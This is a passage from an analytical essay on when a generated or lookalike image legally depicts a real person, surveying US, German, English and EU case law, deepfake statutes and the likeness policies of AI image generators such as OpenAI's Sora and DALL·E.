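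But the defendants had conceded that the Cohens were the people in the photograph, so the court required recognisability in addition to causal origin. The ruling doesn't imply that recognisability alone would be enough. Simons added that a photograph of a hand or foot without identifying features could not support a claim. Benn would say that such a photograph is still of the person whose hand or foot it shows, and the Court of Appeals didn't have to deny this, because it held only that the statute gives that person no remedy.

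The actress Lindsay Lohan sued over *Grand Theft Auto V*, a 2013 video game, although it didn't use a photograph of her. In the game, players can help a celebrity called Lacey Jonas escape from photographers. Jonas describes herself as an "actress slash singer" and the "voice of a generation". Lohan also complained about two artworks showing a blonde woman, one of which has her taking a selfie in a red bikini.

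Fahey held that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait". General words in a statute can cover later inventions, even though the legislature could not have had video games in mind in 1903, and courts had already applied these words to drawings and cartoons. Lohan still lost because nobody could reasonably identify her in the images. The game character Jonas was a "generic artistic depiction" of a woman in her twenties, and the artwork satirised the look of a modern young beachgoer. The makers had not used Lohan's name or photograph in the game. On the same day, in a case about another video game character, the New York Court of Appeals (2018) again held that a computer-generated image can be a portrait but that the plaintiff was not recognisable.

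Fahey didn't ask whether the artists had Lohan in mind, and their intent makes no difference if the result isn't recognisable. New York law would therefore not treat the stranger's face in case B as a portrait of the neighbour either. The neighbour might have a different claim if an advertiser printed the neighbour's name under the stranger's face, because the statute protects names separately from pictures.

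### Doubles chosen for their faces

In 1983 the fashion company Christian Dior ran an advertisement showing a wedding. The guests included a television critic, a model, the actress Ruth Gordon and, just behind them, Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The people behind the campaign knew Onassis would almost certainly refuse to appear, so they asked an agency called Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes for someone who could pass for her.

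On the causal view, the photograph shows Reynolds, because she, not Onassis, stood in front of the camera. In *Jacqueline K. Onassis v. Christian Dior — New York, Inc*, Greenfield (1984) accepted that a photograph may depict only "the person before the lens", but held that the statutory phrase "portrait or picture" is wider and includes a "close and purposeful resemblance to reality". Otherwise, he said, an advertiser whom a celebrity had turned down could hire a double and achieve the same effect. He ordered the defendants not to publish the advertisement again.

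Greenfield relied on a case about Binns, a ship's wireless operator whose distress call had saved hundreds of people. A film company hired an actor to play him, and the Court of Appeals held in 1913 that the picture "was intended to be, and it was, a representation of the plaintiff". This is close to Wollheim's rule about fulfilled intentions. The Dior advertisement included a double of Charles de Gaulle, but the intention to depict him failed. The edge of the picture cut off all but part of his nose and chin, and Greenfield thought him hard to recognise.

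Reynolds argued that nobody could stop her from using her own face. Greenfield limited the order against her to commercial advertisements in which she posed as Onassis, and said that she could still profit from the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays. A generated double involves no lookalike with a claim to use her own face, so an advertiser who asked a generator for a woman who could pass for Onassis would have a weaker defence than Dior did. Lookalike advertising remained common enough to bring Woody Allen to federal court for the third time in three years in *Woody Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc*, where Motley (1988) considered his request to stop it.

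Under German law, a picture of a performer is a portrait of the person portrayed only if it gives the deceptively real impression of being that person. The Federal Court of Justice applied this test in 2021, in a judgment reprinted in the art-law journal Kunstrechtsspiegel (2022). The claim came from a former pupil of the Odenwald School, where the headmaster had abused him for years. A television film told the story through a boy called Frank Hoffmann, and the lower court had found that viewers could recognise the pupil as the model for the character. The Federal Court held that the film still contained no portrait of the pupil, because viewers could see that an actor was playing a part and the portrait was therefore the actor's.

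Tina Turner met this test the following year but still lost her case. A company was promoting *Simply the Best – Die Tina Turner Story*, a show in which another singer performed Turner's hits. The posters showed that singer, with a hairstyle and pose like Turner's, under a title containing Turner's name. The company argued that nobody could mistake a much younger performer for Turner, who was then over 80. The court accepted that viewers might think they were seeing an old photograph, and so held that the posters contained a portrait of Turner. It required only that a "not insignificant part" of the audience believe the picture shows the celebrity, whether because of her face, other characteristic details or her name.

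Turner lost because of artistic freedom. German law allows people to display some portraits for the sake of art, and the court held that this generally covers posters for a tribute show, even when the performer pictured looks deceptively like the star. As Zeitzmann explains, the posters would have been unlawful if they had falsely suggested that Turner supported the show or took part in it, but the court found that they didn't. So using a person's portrait without consent can be lawful even when the audience mistakes the performer for that person.

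The artistic exception doesn't apply to commissioned portraits, because the sitter may have trusted the artist not to show them to others. Turner tried to rely on this, but the court said that only the person actually depicted could do so, and that was the other singer. The same poster was therefore a portrait of Turner under the rule about consent and a picture of the other singer under the rule about commissions. This is a sensible result, since a viewer's mistake can harm Turner but can't create trust between her and a photographer she never met.

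Greenfield's reasoning depends on the advertiser's purpose, whereas the German test, as the court worded it, depends on what the audience believes. The difference matters for case D. Suppose an advertiser asks for a picture of a pop star, gets a real singer's face and prints it without recognising her. It would be hard to call that a purposeful resemblance, but much of the audience would think they were looking at the singer. But the German court wrote its test for cases in which one person represents another. The tribute show was about Turner from the start, so the court didn't have to decide whether an unintended double would count.

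### A robot in a wig

The Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992) concerned an advertisement without a human face. Samsung had commissioned a series of advertisements that joked about a future in which its products were still in use. One showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board from *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." White had not agreed to the advertisement, and the defendants called it the "Vanna White" ad.

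The case note *Vanna White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* reports that White lost under California's statute because the federal appeals court found that the advertisement used neither her name nor her likeness. But the court allowed her to pursue a claim under California's separate, judge-made right of publicity. The majority reasoned that an advertiser can exploit a celebrity's identity without showing their features. The wig, the gown and the board could each have belonged to somebody else, but together they left little doubt that the advertisement referred to White.

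When the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a well-known dissent. He objected that the ruling made it unlawful for advertisers merely to remind people of a celebrity. In his view, people recognized White mostly from the set and the job, so the court had given her an exclusive right to what she did for a living. He thought this would take too much from everyone else, since parody and much other creative work depend on referring to familiar people and things.

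Kozinski's objection is a strong one against treating the robot as a picture of White, but the majority had already denied that it was her likeness. It protected something looser, close to what Magnus called evoking a person. Courts can protect people against being evoked in advertisements without deciding that the advertisements depict them, but the boundary is then much harder to find. Suppose an advertiser asks a generator for a glamorous hostess beside a board of letters and gets a woman with an invented face who makes viewers think of White. Under the majority's reasoning, White might have a claim. In New York she probably wouldn't, because style and persona were not enough for Lohan. A New York court had earlier dismissed a similar suit by the bandleader Guy Lombardo over an actor who conducted "Auld Lang Syne" at a New Year's Eve party but didn't look like him.

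### When nobody chose the resemblance

The accidental double in case C differs from Reynolds and the robot because nobody selected her. Section 51, which Greenfield quotes, mentions knowledge only for exemplary damages, an extra sum a jury may award to punish a defendant who knowingly broke the rule. A plaintiff can get an order to stop, and compensation for actual injury, without proving that the defendant knew. California's statute, by contrast, applies only to knowing uses.

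To stop the clinic's advertisement in New York, the dentist would first have to show that the clinic had used *her* portrait or picture, and the precedents differ on what that takes. Greenfield required a purposeful resemblance, while Fahey quoted with approval a federal decision that "any recognizable likeness" may qualify. Read literally, that phrase would include the dentist, but the judges who used it were explaining that a portrait need not be a photograph.

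In a New York case about coincidence, a Manhattan psychiatrist named Allen sued over a book with a fictional Manhattan psychiatrist called "Dr. Allen". He lost, and Simons later explained that the similarities were "mere coincidence" and that the character did not identify him. A surname and a profession are much less than a face, so the case doesn't settle what would happen if a generated picture matched the plaintiff in every visible detail.

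In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), an English case, a woman sued for defamation over an advertisement for pornography because she happened to look like the model in it. Under English libel law, a publisher could be liable for words that readers took to be about the claimant, such as a name she happened to share, even if it had acted in good faith and never heard of her. The judge refused to extend that rule to pictures because he thought it would restrict freedom of expression too much, so O'Shea lost.

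Keren-Paz thinks the law should protect women in her position when the picture is an intimate fake. His article in the *Journal of Tort Law* starts from the premise that tort law compensates particular people for harm, so a sexual picture of an invented character gives nobody a claim unless viewers could reasonably take it to show a real person. If they could, he thinks that woman should be able to sue, even if the maker thought the character was imaginary and the picture reveals nothing true about her body. He compares private information to a gene that can take several forms. If the gene is private, so is every form of it, and in the same way, if a person's naked body is private, so are false pictures of it. Citing a remark by the UK Supreme Court, he also argues that liability for breach of privacy is likely to be strict in English law, which would make even an innocent distributor liable.

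He doubts that *O'Shea* was rightly decided, but he also argues that it doesn't apply to invented characters. The advertisement in that case truthfully showed a model who had agreed to appear and benefited from it, so the court had reason to protect a real person's legitimate publication. A picture of an invented character involves no such person. His rule would also cover an intimate picture that its maker meant to show one person but that viewers take to show another. Grok's picture of the "unmasked" agent, which viewers took to show the shop owner, would be an example if it were intimate.

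The best objection is that a distributor has no reliable way to comply. A publisher who prints a photograph of a model can find out who she is, but an invented woman has no identity to check, and no search covers all the living women she might resemble. If doubles are even roughly as common as Suchow and Gürkan think, nearly every realistic sexual image could expose its distributor to a claim, and taking more care would barely reduce the risk. The interest in free expression also remains when there is no model, because people have an interest in publishing fiction about imaginary adults.

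Keren-Paz's requirement that viewers' understanding be reasonable would exclude some weak claims. A defender of strict liability could add that the distributor should bear the loss because he chose to publish something realistic and perhaps earns money from it, while the woman did nothing. Anyone unwilling to take the risk, on this view, could publish drawings instead. The argument is fair against a commercial pornographer but less convincing against someone who shares a single picture without payment and does not know that a double exists.

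The objection is strongest against damages for the period before anyone complained, and weak against an order to remove the picture. Once a woman has shown that people who know her take the picture to be of her, the distributor can easily remove it, and continuing to publish it is no longer an accident. A legislature could separate the two remedies much as New York distinguishes an order to stop from a punishment for knowing use. This would give the dentist in case C a remedy if her double appeared in pornography, without making every user guess which strangers a generated face resembles.

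### LeBron James and other recent claims

On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James filed suit in federal court in Manhattan against the makers of Bron, an app that uses AI to research sports bets. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that he accuses them of deliberately violating his publicity rights and trademarks through the app's name and AI-generated images of him. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) describes the advertisement at the centre of the suit, in which a generated figure sits in a locker room and scrolls through the app. According to the complaint, the figure has James's tattoos and voice and wears his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it. Reposts helped the advertisement reach about a million views before someone took it down. James wants damages, the money the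 defendants earned and an order against the use of his name.

If those allegations are true, the case resembles Onassis's, with a generator in place of the lookalike agency. Under Greenfield's reasoning, the resemblance and the defendants' purpose would be enough, so James wouldn't have to show which photographs the generator learned from. The nickname and jersey could also help viewers identify the figure if the face were imperfect, as Turner's name did on the posters. Amico (2026) reported on 5 November, in *LeBron James' reps send cease-and-desist letter to 'Bron AI' betting app*, that James's representatives had sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. An earlier dispute, over AI videos of James, also involved such a letter, according to the OECD's *LeBron James Takes Legal Action Against AI Deepfake Videos Violating His Likeness* (2025).

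Claims over intimate fakes have so far tended to involve plaintiffs whose faces were used deliberately, too. Keren-Paz mentions two such claims, one by a 14-year-old girl in New Jersey who sued a classmate in 2024 for creating and sharing a fake of her, and one by Giorgia Meloni for €100,000 against a father and son in Sardinia.

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a generated face that matched a living person's by accident. *O'Shea* is the closest of these decisions, but it was a defamation case about a photograph of a real model. James's suit is unlikely to settle the question, because he alleges that the company meant people to recognize him.

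## How laws on synthetic images define the person shown

Judges in New York had to apply the phrase "portrait or picture", which the legislature chose in 1903, to video games. Lawmakers have since written definitions with generated images in mind. These often specify precisely how realistic a fake must be, but most describe the connection between the image and the person only with a word such as "appears" or "resembles".

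### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish certain sexual images online without the consent of the person shown. It covers generated images as "digital forgeries", which are intimate pictures of an identifiable individual, made with software, AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person, viewing the picture as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic picture of that individual. A forgery can be made with or without altering a real photograph, so prosecutors don't need to find a source photograph.

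An identifiable individual is someone who

1. "appears in whole or in part" in the picture, and
2. has a face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, "displayed in connection with" it.

The second condition is a resemblance test, but the first, which uses the word "appears", is harder to interpret. "Appears" can't mean that the person stood in front of a camera, because then a picture generated from a text prompt would never count. But if it means only that the picture looks like the person, it adds almost nothing to the second condition. Suppose the invented woman in case C, who happens to look like a living dentist, were shown in a sexual picture. The publisher could argue that "appears" must require more than resemblance, so the dentist does not appear in the picture. The dentist could reply that her patients see her in it. The definition doesn't settle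 which of them is right.

It is also unclear how much the reasonable person knows. Someone who has never met the dentist can judge whether the picture looks like a photograph, but not whether it looks like her.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a publisher commits the offence only if he acts "knowingly". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that neither the Act nor the statute it amends defines that word. A publisher who believes the person shown is imaginary knows that he is publishing a sexual picture, but not that it shows a real person. The US Supreme Court has read "knowingly" in an identity-theft statute to require knowledge that the identity number used belonged to a real person, and a similar reading here would protect him. If the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that he intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or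 that the publication caused it. If it shows a minor, they must instead prove a purpose such as humiliation or sexual gratification.

Two of the imaginary cases that philosophers use probably fall outside the offence. In the first, a man makes a sexual deepfake and never shows it to anyone, so he has not published it. In the second, someone recreates a scene from an actor's own pornographic film, frame by frame. The Act applies only if the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting, and the maker could argue that the actor had. Kirkpatrick thinks that the people shown are wronged in both cases.

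The Act also gave websites and apps that host users' posts until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such pictures. The person shown sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Nobody has to prove what the publisher knew. The dentist would still have to count as an identifiable individual, but platforms have good reason to remove a picture when in doubt, because they are not liable for removing it in good faith even if it turns out to have been lawful.

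### A minor whom nobody has to name

Federal law on sexual images of children uses a different definition, found in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of Title 18. Among other things, the section covers pictures created or altered to make it appear that an "identifiable minor" is engaging in sexual conduct. The minor must be "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, but prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is.

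The images used to make a picture matter here only for deciding who counts as a minor. The person must either have been under 18 when the picture was made or be someone "whose image as a minor was used" in making it. An adult therefore counts as a minor if a childhood photograph of them was used to make the picture.

The rule about proof makes sense for an altered photograph, because investigators can see that a real child was photographed even if they never learn the child's name. A wholly generated face is harder, because almost any realistic face looks like an actual person's. The definition still requires that such a person exist, and it is hard to see how prosecutors could prove this without a name or a source photograph. So prosecutors may in practice need evidence of where the face came from, even though the definition tests recognisability.

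Another part of the section avoids this difficulty by covering computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take to show an actual minor, whether or not the face belongs to a real person. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A 1996 law had banned pictures of what "appears to be" a minor, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that this was unconstitutional for pictures made without actual minors. The following year, Congress replaced "appears to be" with the section's narrower wording. Whether a real child is involved can therefore affect what the government may punish, even when two pictures look equally real.

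### A bill with a rule for coincidence

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), still a bill, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their face and voice in any kind of content. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on 30 September.

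The bill would apply to a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as the likeness of an individual, living or dead. It covers works in which the individual did not "actually" perform or appear, and works in which they did but someone materially altered the original performance. So "appear" in this bill means being present at the recording, whereas under the TAKE IT DOWN Act a person can appear in a picture made without them.

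The bill does not specify who must be able to identify the person. A publisher would be liable only if it actually knew that the material was an unauthorised replica, or wilfully avoided knowing. For platforms that host other people's posts, a formal notice would replace this requirement. Labelling the picture as AI-generated would not be a defence. Satire, news and some biographical uses would be exempt unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

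The Judiciary Committee added a provision that addresses case C directly. A publisher would not be liable if

1. the resemblance is "purely coincidental", and
2. the real person either has not achieved public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value.

A disclaimer that any resemblance is coincidental would not count as evidence for this defence. Unlike the dentist, a celebrity whose face sells products could sue even if the resemblance were coincidental.

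This is a reasonable way to protect publishers from strangers they have no means of finding, but it is much less reasonable once the dentist has come forward. A resemblance that was a coincidence when the clinic made the advertisement is still a coincidence after she complains, so the clinic could knowingly keep using her double. She could notify a platform hosting the advertisement, and the platform would have to remove it to keep its protection from liability. But the clinic could reply with a notarised statement invoking the coincidence rule, and the platform could then restore the advertisement after 14 days unless she sued. If she did sue, she would probably lose. The provision would work better if its protection ended when the publisher learned of the resemblance.

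"Purely coincidental" could also refer to either intention or origin. In case F, the user never meant to show the woman at the conference, but the picture looks like her because of her photograph, so it would be a stretch to call the likeness a coincidence. If origin matters, a publisher relying on the defence might need to know what was in the generator's training data, which the companies behind the leading closed generators don't publish.

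The bill would do little to make those companies check for doubles. A company that supplies a generator would be liable for users' replicas only if the product were mainly designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial purpose, or were promoted for that use. The bill also imposes no duty to monitor, with narrow exceptions for copies of replicas that someone has already reported.

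### A performer who is nobody

A New York law requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", a digital figure intended to give the impression of a human performance by someone "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. The duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows the advertisement contains such a figure. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

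Under the definition, the maker must intend the figure to seem human, but whether it counts as a real performer depends on whether anyone can recognise it. Suppose Tilly Norwood appeared in a New York advertisement. If Briony Monroe were right that the character is recognisable as her, the disclosure law would not cover the figure, but Monroe might have a claim under the state's older law on portraits. If the studio were right that the character resembles nobody in particular, the advertiser would have to disclose that the performer was synthetic. An advertiser who knew how the figure was made could not easily deny both the resemblance to Monroe and the duty to disclose.

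The definition does not settle what happens when only a few people recognise the figure. The dentist's patients might recognise her while other New Yorkers see an invented woman. The dentist may also not count as a "performer", in which case the advertisement would need a disclosure despite the resemblance.

### Resemblance and imitation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. Since August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make such content has had to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic or satirical work. The definition does not require the maker to have had anyone in mind, or the face to have come from anyone's photograph. Read literally,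 it covers a generated face that resembles a real person by chance. This may seldom matter, because the definition also covers objects and places, so a realistic picture of an invented dentist could be a deepfake if the building in it resembles a real one.

Sexual fakes can wrong people even when every viewer knows they are fake, so disclosure does not solve the problem. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to produce and then publish material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent and where serious harm is likely. Member states have until June 2027 to comply. After the controversy over sexual images from Grok, the European Parliament proposed in March 2026 to add a ban on AI systems that make intimate pictures resembling an identifiable real person without consent. Negotiators agreed on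 a ban in May, to apply from 2 December 2026. The ban is aimed at systems rather than individual pictures, so before anybody types a prompt, a company has to consider whom its generator could show.

Denmark's approach is closer to the NO FAKES bill. In 2025 its government proposed amending the Copyright Act to ban publishing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death and would not depend on fame. The government originally planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. "Imitation" is narrower than "resemblance", at least in ordinary use, because a picture can resemble someone by chance, while imitating someone usually means copying them. On that reading, the invented dentist would not be an imitation of a woman whose face played no part in generating the image,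 though a court more concerned with the effect on viewers could disagree.

In England and Wales, sharing a fake sexual image of someone without their consent has been an offence since January 2024, and making one has been a separate offence since February 2026. A person commits the newer offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that adult's consent, and without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the adult in an intimate state. Someone who met these conditions but kept the image secret would still be guilty, though probably not under the American Act.

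The English offence requires intention as well as resemblance, but the wording leaves some doubt about what the maker must intend. Someone who generates an imaginary woman intends to create an intimate image, but not one of the dentist, and he has no belief about whether she consents. If "intentionally" applies only to making the picture, he might be guilty because it happens to resemble her. The more natural reading is that he must intend to create an image *of* a real person, which excludes case C. It would probably also exclude a user in case D who asked for an intimate picture of "a famous pop star" and did not recognise the singer who appeared.

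### The definitions compared

| Law | Status | Link between image and person | Whose view counts | Must it pass as real? | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | In force; platforms had to have a removal process by May 2026 | Resemblance, plus the unclear "appears in" | A reasonable person | Yes | Knowing publication, plus harm for adults or a listed purpose for minors |
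| "Identifiable minor", US | In force | Resemblance; use of a childhood image can bring in an adult | Not specified | Not for this part of the definition | Set by the separate offences, which require knowledge |
| NO FAKES bill, US | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | Resemblance, with a limited defence for coincidence | Not specified | It must be highly realistic, but a label is no defence | Actual knowledge or wilful avoidance; notice for platforms |
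| Synthetic-performer law, New York | In force since June 2026 | No recognisable performer | Not specified | It must be meant to seem like a human performance | Actual knowledge |
| AI Act disclosure rule, EU | In force since August 2026 | Resemblance | "A person" | Yes | None stated |
| Directive on sexual fakes, EU | Member states must comply by June 2027 | Resemblance: the person appears to take part | Not specified | It must make the activity appear to happen | Intention, with serious harm likely |
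| Likeness bill, Denmark | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Imitation, which may mean resemblance or copying | Not specified | It must be realistic | None stated for the basic rule |
| Creating purported intimate images, England and Wales | In force since February 2026 | Resemblance and probably intention | Not specified | It must look like a photograph or film | Intentional creation without a reasonable belief in consent |

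### Three cases under two laws

The EU's disclosure rule and the NO FAKES bill both depend heavily on resemblance but lead to different results. Suppose the bill has become law and a company uses realistic versions of the pictures from cases B, C and D in advertisements.

In case B, the company prints the neighbour's name under a stranger's face. Neither law helps the neighbour much, because the picture doesn't resemble the neighbour and a name is not a visual likeness, although it may make people think the picture shows the neighbour. The advertisement may still need a label in Europe because of something else it resembles.

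In case C, the European rule would require a label because the picture resembles the living dentist, even if nobody at the company has heard of her. Her patients would learn from the label that the picture is artificial, but not that it isn't meant to be her. Under the American bill she would have no claim, because the resemblance is coincidental and she isn't well known.

In case D, the singer's fame matters a great deal under the NO FAKES bill but not under the European rule. A label would satisfy the European rule, though other laws might still forbid the advertisement. Under NO FAKES, a label would not help the company, and the defence for coincidence would not apply because the singer's face is famous and valuable. The company would still not be liable unless it recognised her or wilfully avoided finding out. Once it knew, it could escape liability only by withdrawing the picture as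 soon as was feasible. The singer can therefore make the company stop using the picture, but the dentist cannot, even though neither likeness was intended.

### Whether an accidental match is personal data

European data-protection law may give the dentist another route. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information "relating to" an identified or identifiable living person. An uploaded photograph of a recognisable colleague, as in case E, clearly qualifies, and so does a near-copy of a training photograph if someone can tell who is in it. Whether the picture of the dentist's double qualifies depends on whether it relates to the dentist and whether it makes her identifiable.

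The EU's Court of Justice has held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The clinic's picture seems to show an imaginary woman, and the clinic had no purpose concerning the dentist who resembles her. The best argument for treating the picture as the dentist's personal data is its effect, because she loses patients as a result of the advertisement. But the picture would then become her personal data only because of what happens after its publication, and the clinic could not have known in advance that it had any duties to her.

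It isn't obvious that the dentist is identifiable either. The regulation takes account of the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and reverse image searches are now cheap. But a search that starts from an invented face and finds the dentist has produced a false match, because the woman in the picture doesn't exist. The picture is probably not the dentist's personal data as long as it is only a face that happens to match hers. The EU's highest court does not appear to have settled the point.

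The answer changes once somebody connects the picture to the dentist. If a patient posts it with her name, or a search service records the face as hers, the combination is information about her and can be personal data even though it is false. Europe's data-protection authorities noted in 2007 guidance that information need not be true to count. The dentist could then ask whoever controls the record to correct or erase it. The same reasoning would apply to the shop owner whose name people attached to Grok's "unmasked" agent, if European law governed the case. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but posting the picture publicly online generally doesn't qualify.

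A company that wanted to prevent generated faces from resembling real people would have to compare them with embeddings of real people's faces. The GDPR generally forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless that person explicitly consents or another listed exception applies. The company might therefore need consent from everyone whose face it uses for comparison.

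## What image generators refuse, and which test each rule applies

Two companies that both ban images of real people may refuse different things, because one checks the request for names, which tests the user's intention, and the other checks the finished picture for known faces, which tests resemblance. A rule about uploaded photographs tests origin.

OpenAI's current wording is closest to a resemblance test. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A crude cartoon of a minister would probably be acceptable, since nobody would take it for a photograph, but a realistic picture of the minister taking a bribe would not. A separate ban on non-consensual intimate content has no such condition, so it covers even obvious fakes. The likeness rule is hard to apply to case C. The clinic's advertisement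 could easily confuse the dentist's patients, but someone who doesn't know a person exists probably can't "use" that person's likeness.

A policy of this kind sets out what users may do. The model and the filters around it produce the refusals, and they may let through requests the policy forbids and block requests it allows.

### From a block on famous people to an opt-out

OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E generators from making any image of a public figure, whatever the picture showed. It dropped this rule in March 2025, when it built a new generator into ChatGPT. It began allowing pictures of adult public figures, within the limits it set for edited photographs of anyone, such as those on erotic or hateful images. Adults who didn't want to appear could opt out. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures under 18. It expected the change to help with education, history,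 satire and political speech.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She didn't want the company to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so anyone the models could depict would be able to join the opt-out list.

Such a list works best when the user types a name, because the system can then refuse before it generates anything. In case D the user names nobody, so the list protects the singer only if a later check recognises her face. It does little for the neighbour in case B, whom the model can't draw from a name anyway. The person shown also has to learn that the list exists and repeat the opt-out request to every company that keeps one. The website BGR criticised OpenAI for making deepfakes so easy and recalled that Scarlett Johansson had spoken out against one that used her likeness.

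OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this required a user to get a senator's permission before uploading a photograph of the senator, even though the user could type the senator's name and get much the same picture without asking anyone. The difference makes some sense, because a generator can depict a person from a name only if many photographs of that person are online, and most such people are in public life, whereas an upload works for anyone.

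Whether a picture was generated or uploaded mattered even more for children. In March 2025 the generator could produce a realistic picture of an invented child in a garden, but OpenAI did not let users edit an uploaded realistic photograph of a child. A program sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither, and OpenAI set it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the program identified 97 per cent of the realistic children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed something else. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own photographs.

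### Consent in Sora

OpenAI chose a stricter rule for Sora 2, the video generator it released in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not generate public figures from text, and the system was meant to block all other real people too, unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. A cameo, which OpenAI later renamed a character, was a recording of a person's own face and voice. The person decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The recording is about the best evidence a company can get, because it shows both where the face came from and that the person agreed.

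The block sometimes failed. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise that all individuals would have the right to determine "how and whether they can be simulated".

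Living people had to opt in to Sora by recording a cameo, which dead people can't do. Biometric Update describes Sora videos of Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store, and others of Princess Diana and Kurt Cobain. After King's estate objected, OpenAI said that there were free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. An estate could therefore opt out by asking OpenAI to stop the use of a dead person's likeness. Fortune (2025) noted that it wasn't clear whom OpenAI would count as a public or historical figure. The arrangement gives nobody a veto over depictions of Julius Caesar, which seems right. It suits estates with lawyers but does little for an ordinary family whose son died last month.

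In March 2026 OpenAI let Sora users upload photographs of family and friends, as long as they first stated that everyone in the picture had agreed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) says that these videos had tighter limits than videos made with characters. The tighter limits were reasonable, because a user's word is weaker evidence of consent than a recording by the person shown. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shutting Sora down, and pointed to the computing power it used. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end of developers' access. So OpenAI's most thorough system of consent lasted about seven months, and complaints about likeness don't appear to have ended it.

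### Names, faces and models that anyone can download

Other companies have used different tests. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 after the program drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. When Google restored the feature that August, it excluded depictions of minors and of photorealistic, identifiable individuals. Whether someone is identifiable depends on resemblance. A year later, Google advertised a new model's ability to keep a user's own face consistent across edits, which a strict ban on identifiable people would have made impossible.

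Midjourney tested for names in March 2024, when it blocked prompts that mentioned Joe Biden or Donald Trump ahead of the US presidential election. This kind of block is easy to implement and understand, but it stops a prompt for a harmless birthday card as readily as one for a fake arrest photo. It also doesn't apply when a famous person's face appears in an image but the prompt doesn't name them.

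Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, prohibits non-consensual intimate images in its terms of use. But when someone runs an open model on their own computer, the company doesn't see the prompt or the result, so it can't refuse a particular request. It can only leave material out of the training data or train the model not to produce certain things, and a user can undo some of that by training the model further on photographs of one person.

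| Rule | Evidence it uses | Closest test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney's 2024 block on two candidates | A name in the prompt | Intention | A famous face that nobody named |
| OpenAI's opt-out list | A name, or a face that a later check recognises | Intention, then resemblance | People who don't know about the list |
| OpenAI's 2025 rule on editing photographs | An uploaded photograph | Origin | The same picture made from a name |
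| Characters in Sora | A recording by the person shown | Origin, with consent | People who have died |
| Google's 2024 rule on identifiable people | The finished face | Resemblance | Private people whom no check recognises |
| OpenAI's current rule on likeness | A likeness that could mislead viewers | Resemblance | Insulting pictures that are obviously fake |

### Grok and the photographs on X

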